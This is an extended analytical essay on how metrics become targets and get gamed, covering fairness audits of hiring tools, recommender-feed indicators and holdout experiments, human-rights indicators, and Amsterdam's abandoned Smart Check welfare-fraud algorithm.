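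People write substantial comments in furious arguments as well as to friends who have had a baby. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational because outrage now spread further, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. In 2020 the company removed part of the formula for posts about politics and health. The documents are a leaked selection, and Facebook denied that its ranking had caused wider political divisions, but they do show that its own staff reported that the kinder-sounding target had backfired.

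### Reactivity and value capture

Political parties that rewrite their posts to suit an algorithm are an example of what sociologists call reactivity, which means people changing what they do because someone is measuring them. Reactivity includes cheating, but much of it is honest. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high entrance-test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count.

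Publishing the rankings also helped to make them true. Part of a school's position depended on its reputation among lawyers and academics, who knew little about most schools and could fall back on the previous year's list. A school that dropped a few places then attracted weaker applicants. An audit might therefore have shown the ranking's predictive validity improving, but only because the schools were becoming more like their scores.

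British universities have had the same trouble. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, remarks that audits are supposed to test academics' performance, but everybody knows they test how well academics adapt to being audited. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes managers who optimise teaching indicators and academics who choose research topics to please journals. Some are just trying to survive in a demanding system, so it would be unfair to call them all cheats.

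C. Thi Nguyen, the philosopher who criticised transparency, describes a worse problem that he calls value capture. A person or institution with rich and subtle values encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason with that version instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and, a year later, walk around her kitchen at midnight with a sore knee to reach 10,000 steps.

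The hospital manager who leaves patients in an ambulance knows that they are still waiting, but a captured manager wouldn't. If a company's fairness team has spent five years keeping the impact ratio above 0.8, its members may sincerely believe that a ratio of 0.81 means the tool is fair, and that a rejected applicant who complains has misunderstood. Asking them whether they care about fairness won't detect this, because they will sincerely say yes. Asking when they last changed a tool that had passed would reveal more.

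### Is this a special problem for AI?

Thomas and Uminsky think AI worsens the problems of turning a metric into a target. They argue that every metric is a proxy for what people care about, and that pressure to improve the proxy weakens that connection. Training an AI model usually means adjusting it until some number improves, so the measure is the target from the start, and computers are extremely good at improving numbers. They add that metrics favour the short term, and that technology companies collect many of their metrics from products designed to be addictive.

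Software that grades essays in at least 22 American states rewards long sentences and sophisticated vocabulary, so computer-generated gibberish can get high marks. The bank Wells Fargo pressed its staff to sell more products to each customer, and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

The general warning is well supported, but much of the evidence, including the cases of Wells Fargo's staff and the contractors in Texarkana, isn't about AI. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results also suggest that stronger optimisation isn't always harmful, since higher scorers still tend to be better when errors follow a bell curve. But they offer a better reason to worry about AI in particular. A recommender system changes what its users like, so a test on stored data can miss a failure that the system will cause once people use it.

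None of this is a reason to abandon metrics. Thomas (2019) writes "I am not opposed to metrics" in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, and she thinks people can use data to go beyond hunches.

### Do the remedies work?

Thomas and Uminsky propose using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. A later version of their paper adds outside audits.

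Using several metrics can sometimes stop a failure completely. For example, anyone who sees each group's true positive rate next to the gap between groups can easily spot levelling down. Whether several metrics prevent deliberate gaming depends on who decides what counts as a pass. Suppose a bad tool has a 30% chance of passing each of six fairness metrics, and the results are independent. If the vendor can advertise any metric the tool passes, the chance that it has at least one to advertise is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). If the tool must pass all six, its chance of passing is below one in a thousand (0.3⁶).

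Real fairness metrics overlap, which makes both figures less extreme. But some of them can't all be met at once when the groups are qualified at different rates, so a rule requiring tools to pass every metric would reject good tools as well as bad ones. Somebody has to choose which metrics matter before seeing the results. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that listing every available metric doesn't remove the need to justify that choice.

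Thomas and Uminsky mention the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. A lawyer can't easily fake all seven. But someone has to judge mentoring, so part of the protection comes from bringing back human discretion, and a lawyer can flatter the person who judges her. I think using several metrics usually makes gaming harder rather than preventing it, which is still useful if honest improvement then becomes easier than gaming.

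A target is harder to game when the people under pressure to meet it don't control all the data. English hospitals could reclassify a trolley, but they couldn't fill in their patients' surveys. If their funding had depended on the surveys, though, some would probably have started coaching patients. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns that the qualities people want from a metric often conflict. For example, a vendor that knows exactly how a test works can train its tool to pass, but a secret test is harder for applicants to challenge.

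Outside audits have a good record when the auditor can look for what the organisation would rather hide. An outside evaluator discovered what the contractors in Texarkana were doing, for example. But *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), which catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or around algorithmic auditing, found that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify without common standards. GMF's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* adds that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can be used to excuse a bad system. An audit based on invented test data, which New York allowed, would be an example.

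Qualitative accounts are most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to count. A patient who describes waiting three hours in an ambulance has identified a fault in the definition of waiting that data collected under that definition would not reveal. People affected by a metric can often see such faults in advance. Thomas points out that most teachers could have predicted what would happen if districts judged them mainly by test scores.

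### Targets that helped

Some targets improve the outcome they are meant to represent, even while people game them. The best example is the four-hour limit in English emergency departments. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that it cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their mortality by 14%. The limit also distorted treatment by leading doctors to admit more patients to hospital wards, at considerable expense. The economists found strong signs that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives.

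Waiting time was a good target because delay is itself dangerous for a very ill person. A hospital that hurried to meet the target was usually doing what its patients needed, whereas a contractor who taught children the answers to a test did nothing useful for them. An inspector who found the queue of ambulances would have had good reason to measure the wait from each ambulance's arrival, but much less reason to abolish the time limit.

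## Indicators proposed by researchers and civil society

Nobody has found a measure of fairness, transparency or agency that works as well as waiting time does for emergency care, so researchers and campaigners have proposed other ways to collect and report evidence about these values. The proposals differ in who supplies the data, what readers get, and which problems with ordinary metrics they fix.

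### Several aims and no pass mark

Michelle Lee, Luciano Floridi and Jatinder Singh proposed Key Ethics Indicators in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, the paper that sorts inequality into five layers. The name imitates "key performance indicators", but a manager who uses them doesn't get a pass or a fail. She gets several models with their results on several stated aims, and she has to pick one and explain why. The process has six steps:

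1. Define success for this use, including what each kind of error does to people and whether it threatens any fundamental right.
2. Identify which layers of inequality affect the outcome.
3. Identify biases that enter while the model is being built, such as data that leave out some groups.
4. Decide how to deal with them. This may mean changing how the company finds its customers instead of changing the model.
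5. Turn the aims into metrics, build several models and calculate the trade-offs.
6. Choose a model, give reasons and keep a record.

One example compares five algorithms that predict whether borrowers will default. It considers two aims: financial inclusion, measured by the total expected value of the loans each algorithm would allow, and access for Black borrowers, measured by how often they would be refused. Random forest beat naive Bayes on both, so those two could be ranked without weighting one aim against the other. Choosing between a decision tree and logistic regression was harder, because the decision tree would allow $15.6 million more in loans, equivalent to 103 loans of median size, but would raise the refusal rate for Black applicants by 3.8 percentage points.

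A lender that picks the decision tree accepts one extra percentage point of refusals for about every $4.1 million of lending. Like the weights in a composite score, this ratio expresses a trade-off between two goals, but the manager sees it in dollars and refusals. A critic can argue that the lending does not justify the extra refusals. The comparison would also expose some levelling down, because a model that equalised refusals by lending less to everyone would have a lower lending total.

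The method doesn't protect aims that are hard to count. Lee and colleagues list autonomy, including borrowers' privacy, among the aims of credit scoring, but their worked comparison has no figure for it, so a model that needed far more personal data would look no worse. Step five can also reintroduce weak proxies. For hiring, the paper suggests measuring employees' performance through annual reviews, which may reflect the reviewers' prejudices. The lending figures are estimates of what the models would do, so they don't show whether a lender who followed the six steps would treat borrowers better.

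### Starting from rights

With Key Ethics Indicators, the organisation being assessed can choose its own aims, whereas human-rights indicators start from obligations that a government has already accepted. The United Nations (2011) defines these indicators as specific information about human rights standards that helps people monitor whether those standards are being promoted.

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, set out the method in *Human Rights Indicators* (2012). An assessor divides a right into its main attributes, then chooses a cluster of indicators for each, as CGLJ's *UN Publishes Guide for Measuring Human Rights* (2013) explains. Structural indicators cover laws and institutions, process indicators cover what the authorities do, and outcome indicators cover what happens to people.

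OHCHR wrote the guide for assessing states, but the method extends naturally to a public agency's software. Universal Credit, the British benefit whose software could count two months' wages as one, bears on the right to social security. One attribute of that right might be that people receive the correct amount:

| Type | Possible indicator | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether claimants have a legal right to challenge an automated calculation of their income | Legislation |
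| Process | Median number of days the agency takes to correct a wrong calculation | The agency's case records |
| Outcome | Share of claimants underpaid because two wages fell in one assessment period | An independent check of a sample of claims |

If claimants have a right to challenge how their payment was calculated but corrections take nine months, the structural indicator will be good and the process indicator bad. If corrections are quick but most underpaid people never notice the mistake, only the outcome indicator will show the problem. A test of whether the software followed its own rules could miss both problems, because the software may have correctly applied a bad rule.

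Measuring outcomes alone isn't enough either. OHCHR gives the example of counting arbitrary detentions, which measures the size of a violation but doesn't explain why the authorities are failing to prevent it. The draft European bias standard has the opposite weakness, since it recommends testing outcomes but doesn't require it.

In the guide's foreword, Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner, warns that devising an indicator is not value-neutral. She also says that the indicators are unsuitable for ranking states and can't replace judicial and qualitative assessment. In her example, just before the Arab Spring, some reports still praised the region's economic and social progress, while UN human rights bodies and civil society groups were describing censorship, exclusion and political repression.

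UN committees use such indicators when they examine governments. One committee commended Laos for raising women's share of seats in its National Assembly from 9.4% to 22.9%. Another urged the United Kingdom to keep its promise to reduce health inequalities by 10% by 2010. These cases do not show that the indicators caused governments to behave better.

### From a value down to something an auditor can check

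An auditor who accepts that transparency matters still needs to know what to look for. In *From Principles to Practice* (2020), the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a chain with four links: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For transparency, one criterion could be that a company discloses where its training data came from. The indicator would be whether it has documented this, and the observables would be the possible answers, from a complete log to no record at all. (The group uses "indicator" more narrowly than usual, for a question that makes a criterion checkable.)

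The answers produce a grade from A to G for each value, shown on a label like the energy labels on fridges. A buyer who doubts a grade can trace it back to the answer that produced it. Because the values are graded separately, nobody has to weigh fairness against transparency. However, someone still has to weigh the criteria within each value, and a company with complete documents could get a good grade for transparency even if no customer understood them.

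*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) starts from a theory of what makes a life go well: the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, in which well-being depends on what people are actually able to do and be. An evaluator picks the capabilities that matter in a particular field, such as bodily health, and then chooses qualitative or quantitative measures of the system's effect on them. The results go on a "Human Impact Scorecard".

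Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One gives more false alarms, which waste staff time and lead to unnecessary treatment. The other misses more cases, so those patients are treated later, when treatment is less likely to help. The scorecard gives the hospital a reason to weigh the two errors by their effects on patients, but the hospital still has to estimate those effects.

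An expert whom Jenkins and Nericcio interviewed suggested that engineers could take reliable numbers for moral concerns and have a model maximise or minimise them directly. This is probably the riskiest way to use such a scorecard, because the model could improve the numbers without improving people's lives.

### A metric for a model of democracy

Theory can also specify what a metric should aim for. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek et al., 2021) does this for news recommendation. Editors often say they want "diverse" recommendations, but what counts as good diversity depends on what they think news is for. In a deliberative model of democracy, citizens should meet competing views on equal terms. In a participatory model, news should reflect the range of views in society, and in a critical model, it should give extra room to voices that usually go unheard.

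One of their metrics, representation, compares the viewpoints in the recommended articles with the mix that the chosen model calls for. A standard formula for the distance between two distributions is

distance = Σ p(v) × log₂[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the share that viewpoint v should have and q(v) is the share it gets. The distance is zero when the two match. Suppose that 80% of people support a new airport runway and 20% oppose it, and that the recommended articles divide in the same way:

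| Model of democracy | Target (support, oppose) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 80%, 20% | 0 |
| Deliberative | 50%, 50% | 0.32 |
| Critical, with the shares reversed | 20%, 80% | 1.20 |

The same articles score perfectly under one model and poorly under another, so an editor who publishes the distance should also name the model.

The calculation depends on software or people labelling each article's viewpoint correctly. Equal shares can also be a bad target. A newspaper that gave equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would score well on deliberative representation but misinform its readers. Vrijenhoek and other colleagues later calculated similar metrics for several recommenders using stored data from Microsoft News. These results can show whether the recommenders differ, but not whether readers become better informed citizens.

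### Better Feeds

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed design for social media in *Better Feeds*. They belong to a working group of academics, campaigners and people with industry experience, convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. They want platforms to stop maximising short-term engagement and instead serve "long-term user value", meaning the preferences people have when they think ahead.

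Some researchers think a platform should rely first on the preferences that users state in their settings, because engagement can reflect impulses that people regret. If those preferences are missing, the platform can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions of how users who did not answer a survey would have responded.

The working group asks for four kinds of evidence about whether a platform is doing this.

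**Ranking weights.** Cooper and Chapman explain in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* that many feeds predict how likely a user is to click, like or share each post, multiply each prediction by a weight and add the results. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish all the inputs and the quartile each weight falls in. They don't ask for the exact weights, which are hard to interpret and which companies might call trade secrets. But quartiles can hide large differences between weights. If a feed's eight weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 30, the top quartile contains both 7 and 30, and a reader can't tell that one counts more than four times as much as the other.

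**Team metrics.** The working group wants companies to publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the feed. A platform may track thousands of metrics, and publishing them all would not show outsiders which ones matter. If the teams' metrics all measure engagement, a company's statement about users' well-being means little. A company could easily publish one list and give its staff another, so an independent auditor would check that the two match.

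In the proposed holdout experiments, a platform picks a representative group of users and freezes their version of the product for at least 12 months while everyone else gets the updates. It then compares the two groups on retention, survey answers, and broader measures such as well-being, and publishes the results. A new group starts each year. The long period matters because good changes can look bad at first. If a platform sends fewer annoying notifications, daily use may fall within weeks, and a team judged every quarter would probably reverse the change before anyone learned whether users were happier.

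Companies could rig this experiment. If engineers stop updating the models behind the frozen version, it will get worse, and the new version will look good by comparison. The auditor therefore has to inspect both versions and check who is in each group. The experiment also tests only a year's changes, because both groups start with the same feed. If that feed already makes people miserable and the company changes nothing, the experiment will find no difference.

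The working group also proposes that platforms publish measures of harm to groups at risk, such as how many teenagers use an app at night or receive unwanted contact. An average across all users can hide these harms, just as pooled hiring figures hid disparities in individual jobs. Meta surveyed minors about unwanted sexual advances, but the findings became public only through litigation. The proposed duty excludes the United States, where the constitutional protection of speech may limit what the law can force companies to disclose.

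Parts of the design could fit into existing European law. The brief for EU policymakers, also called *Better Feeds* (2025), proposes treating inputs and weights as the "main parameters" that platforms must already explain under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. It also proposes that auditors examine the holdout experiments during their yearly audits.

### How the campaigners' briefings differ

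Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, and the campaign network People vs. Big Tech also want platforms to stop ranking by engagement, but they look for different evidence. Their briefing *Fixing Recommender Systems* lists questions the European Commission could ask about the risk assessments platforms first had to submit in August 2023. The groups want to know the weight given to each behavioural signal, not just its quartile, and want regulators, researchers and auditors to get the technical details.

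One useful indicator would be how many users account for 10%, 20% and 30% of all interactions, because a small minority can dominate what a platform learns about its users. In research on popular American Facebook pages and groups, the top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions. Among 219 particularly active commenters in a random sample, 68% had spread misinformation, posted spam-like material, incited violence or made bigoted comments.

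Another proposed indicator is the share of recommended content that the platform itself has classified as "borderline", or likely to break the rules. The platform supplies both the recommendations and the classification, so it could improve the figure by labelling less content as borderline. English hospitals improved their figures in a similar way when they reclassified trolleys as beds. To check the figure, a regulator would need to label a sample of the content independently.

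A later briefing, People vs. Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, proposes changes to platform design. By default, feeds would use only the interests people declare and the feedback they deliberately give, not inferences from their behaviour. Platforms would also drop infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that are on by default. Moehring and colleagues, by contrast, think a ban on personalisation would be misdirected, because a personalised feed can also serve someone's long-term preferences.

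The campaigners' design rules are easier to check than the results of a holdout experiment. An inspector can open an app and see whether videos play automatically, whereas a holdout takes a year and needs the company's cooperation. But complying with a design rule doesn't establish that anybody is better off, which the holdout is meant to test, so a regulator could sensibly use both.

### What happened on real platforms

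Large companies have run long holdouts, which shows that they are feasible. For years, Meta kept some users free of advertisements and Twitter kept some free of personalised feeds. The research on Twitter found that the algorithm amplified politicians and other accounts on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries studied. Engagement figures alone would not have revealed this.

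Such experiments are still unusual. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter. Some companies do use smaller parts of the design. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such as "inspiration" when it evaluates new models, and the dating app Hinge asks people how their dates went.

The best evidence on alternative feeds comes from an experiment that didn't need the platforms' permission. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news, or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans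 and Democrats. Three members of the *Better Feeds* working group took part in the research, but it didn't test the group's own proposals.

Across the five alternatives combined, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the average increase over recent decades. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change measurably.

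Whether these feeds were better depends on how much a small reduction in hostility is worth compared with a slightly worse experience. A single "user value" score would hide that judgment in its weights, while reporting the results separately, as Lee and colleagues recommend, lets readers debate it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it changed what participants saw but not anyone's incentives for posting, so the effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

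Moehring and colleagues object that chronological feeds reward people for posting constantly and can show users more abuse and untrustworthy content. But Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week test on the social network Bluesky around the same election, both a chronological feed and one designed to diversify content showed people less contentious material than an engagement-based feed, and users still had a positive experience. Chronological feeds may work better on some platforms than others.

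### Cost, blame and whose values

All of this costs money, and the expense would be hardest on small companies. If a holdout needs 10,000 people to give a clear result, it would include 20% of users on a platform with 50,000 but only 0.02% on one with 50 million. The obvious remedy is to require long holdouts only from large platforms, which already have the staff and software to run experiments.

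Adding indicators can also weaken accountability. If an organisation spreads forty indicators across ten departments, every manager can point to one that improved, and nobody has to answer for the overall result. Thomas and Uminsky's advice to use several metrics doesn't solve this unless someone has to interpret the results as a whole. The last of Lee and colleagues' six steps helps because it requires a decision-maker to choose and record the reasons. Publishing team metrics also helps because it shows which indicators affect bonuses.

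"Long-term user value" is as contested as fairness. The working group gives people's considered preferences priority over their impulses, but considered preferences can be wrong too. A man may resolve to watch only serious documentaries because he thinks he ought to, and have a duller life as a result. Companies could also exploit the term's vagueness. Moehring and colleagues let each platform choose its own measures, and mention daily use over time as one possibility. A platform that relied on daily use alone would be reporting long-term engagement as user value.

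Proponents of measuring long-term value say that platforms must disclose how they measure it, and that regulators can check the results by surveying users directly. Regulators in Britain and Australia already run such surveys, which need no data from the companies. Disclosure and surveys are a reasonable safeguard against a misleading definition, but they can't determine what people's real interests are. The Knight-Georgetown Institute itself accepts that long-term value remains hard to define and measure. The term is easier to defend as a heading for several published results than as one number to maximise.

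Experts wrote nearly all of these proposals, and their values affect what gets counted. Human-rights indicators have the best claim to wider authority because governments have ratified the treaties behind them, but no treaty specifies how many days an agency may take to correct a benefit payment. Some questions do need technical knowledge. An engineer is more likely than a claimant to work out why the Universal Credit software miscounts wages, but she has no special authority on how long a family can wait for the money.

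## Affected people in the choice of metrics

One argument for giving claimants a say in how an agency judges its software is that they know their own lives. Another is that people normally have a claim to take part when a public body makes a value judgement that binds them, such as choosing a fairness metric. That claim doesn't depend on what they know, and skill in statistics doesn't give anyone a larger one. A third argument is practical. "Such systems only work when people buy into them", the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles says in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation of an algorithm that screened welfare applications.

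People can take part and still have little influence, though. Mushkani distinguishes people who supply data to a system from people with "procedural standing", who can contest or revise decisions about it. Someone who ticks a box in a fairness survey has only supplied data.

Experts have a claim to a role in choosing metrics because they know which ones conflict and what each would do in practice. Other people can learn this, but it takes time. In the credit-scoring study *I think this is fair*, nine of the 26 participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable effort, even with a purpose-built tool and a researcher in the room. But explaining that two metrics conflict doesn't show which one to give up.

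Elected politicians answer to everybody, including the taxpayers who fund benefits and the residents who would rather spend the money on something else. A panel of welfare recipients doesn't represent those people. But recipients are a minority of voters, so a city council can ignore them with little political risk.

Courts can protect a minority that politicians ignore. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the ruling as one of the first of its kind but finds that its immediate effects were limited because it was tied to the circumstances of the case. A court can therefore stop a system, which an advisory panel can't, but it doesn't choose a better metric for the next system.

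### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to design a fair algorithm. It began work on the algorithm, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register,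 staff would then check each flag, investigate and make the final decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them the model and its documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse admits that this required trust, and that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

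The city had to choose what "fair" meant. These are the results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

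The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose the metric in the second row, which it called the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the metric in the last row because it considered that a measure of the model's efficiency.

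That reason is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice between the second row and the third. The table implies that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones in these data deserved investigation. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was fine would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one. An applicant might well care more about that difference than about whether the two groups have equal false positive shares.

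### The welfare recipients' council

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises its objections:

- The model used facts such as year of birth, and treating age as a sign of fraud is discriminatory.
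- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables, then carried on. The council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. The council was also judging whether the system being piloted should exist, and better engineering could not have changed that judgement.

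Its 3% figure is open to challenge, though the challenge weakens only the second objection. Smart Check looked for incorrect applications, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud, and an uncorrected mistake can leave someone in debt to the city.

### What happened in the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants, and found that it wrongly flagged some groups much more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that the model would no longer learn to associate a foreign nationality with errors. They gave more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant hadn't, and less weight to the opposite cases. They didn't try to correct any other bias.

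In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often:

| | Caseworkers | First model, in tests | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

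In the first tests, applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. Reweighting fixed this on paper, but it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, and the gap in how often a flag was wrong. In the pilot, the biases by nationality and sex reversed. Lighthouse found the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had missed because it hadn't looked at parents at all.

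The model also flagged more people than the city wanted, and Lighthouse found that it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking applications that deserved investigation. One likely cause is that the developers trained it on past investigations, more than half of which had been worthwhile, while caseworkers flag only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain.

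Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account. The model seemed to outperform the old method, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two methods are hard to compare because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. Lighthouse has published the totals behind its figures, so its account is easier to check.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that it would prevent unintended discrimination. De Koning's team had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city estimates that it spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte consultants.

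### What the metric found and what the council said

The metric measured how the model distributed wrongful flags between groups, but the council mostly asked whether the city should score applicants at all, given how few were committing fraud. The council's objections about privacy and democratic control would have been just as strong if the pilot had produced equal false positive shares.

The city also learned things from the measurements that it could not have learned from the council's letter. Nobody had predicted that the bias would change direction. The city tested its caseworkers the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Few organisations run that comparison before they replace people with software. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said its members had always called the existing process discriminatory, but the city now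 had figures. The city went back to that process anyway. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this difficult, because returning to the caseworkers was also a decision to accept their biases.

The two kinds of criticism overlap, because the risk of discrimination was one of the council's reasons. Still, it's fairly clear that the metric had more influence than the council's advice. The advice led to changes in the variables, but the city used the metric to decide whether to continue the project. After the reweighted model passed its test, de Koning recalled, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city stopped only when the same test gave bad results.

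### Asking people which metric they want

Amsterdam consulted people about a finished plan. Researchers have also asked people to choose the metric themselves, and the answers depend heavily on the setting. A 2020 study found that people preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions, while a 2021 study found that people preferred equalised odds for predicting child maltreatment. More recent research examines why the answers vary.

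*I think this is fair* asked 26 people to each act as an auditor for nearly two hours. They decided which features of a credit-scoring model needed protection, picked a metric for each, and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. Nobody chose demographic parity, the idea behind the four-fifths rule. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a person's sex or age does not change their result. Participants also worried about features that no discrimination law mentions. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model treated people unfairly based on whether they had registered a telephone number. For the most popular pairings of feature and metric, participants' limits averaged between 3% and 6%. These are stricter than the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule tolerates, though the comparison is rough because the metrics differ.

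The researchers didn't tell participants whether the model would have approved them, because people tend to rate a system as fairer when it favours them. They also left four other people out of the main analysis. Those four thought fairness meant judging applicants on their ability to repay, and they cared about what went into the model, so their answers didn't fit the format of feature, metric and limit. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of outcomes, but it means people could choose any metric only as long as they accepted that fairness meant comparing outcomes.

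Small changes in what people know can change what they prefer. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, mostly young and technically educated, to rate systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems:

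- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When participants had no figures for the separate models, they preferred the equivalent of the first option. When they saw a gap like this one, they gave the unequal third option the highest average rating, although the first would help Race B without making Race A worse off. The third option's lead over the first was statistically weak, but its lead over the second was clear. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original gap as a baseline. Participants may also have thought the gap reflected how hard the task was. When Race A had more training data, participants usually favoured keeping the gap if Race A did worse, but had no clear preference if it did better.

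A city that wanted public support for an unequal model could probably raise it by showing people the inequality first. An honest survey can also influence people's answers, because it has to give them some information.

Other disagreements are harder to change. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, with 1,193 people in total. Almost everyone approved of an algorithm that ignored demographic groups and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. Participants disagreed about an "affirmative" algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment they split by politics, with liberals rating it as highly as the algorithm that ignored groups and conservatives rating it as badly as the one that favoured privileged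 groups. In the bail experiment they split by race, with minority participants in favour.

Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were systematically unjust made no difference to the split between them. Lima and colleagues trace that split to an earlier disagreement about which groups, if any, are marginalised. Neither a metric nor a better explanation of it can resolve that disagreement.

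### Who gets heard

Even when anyone may comment on proposed rules, better-organised groups can have more influence, as happened in New York. While the city was writing the rules for Local Law 144, its audit law for hiring tools, it received comments from employers, auditors, researchers and civil rights groups. Groves and colleagues analysed those comments and, as Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that industry lobbying shaped the law's definition of the tools it covers. Lobbying also helped keep the audits focused on race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age, although discrimination on those grounds is a long-standing concern in employment.

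This definition lets employers decide that their own software is exempt. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the room for interpretation could let bad actors pick the results they liked. Employers had legitimate concerns about cost and practicality, and a rule written without their input might have been unworkable. But the applicants who lost most from the narrower scope had no comparable lobby.

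Who gets heard matters even more when a company sells the same system in many countries. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries and asked them to define values such as fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context. The experts described privacy as belonging to communities as well as individuals. They understood transparency more as accountability that builds trust than as technical disclosure, and fairness more as equal access and representation than as equal results.

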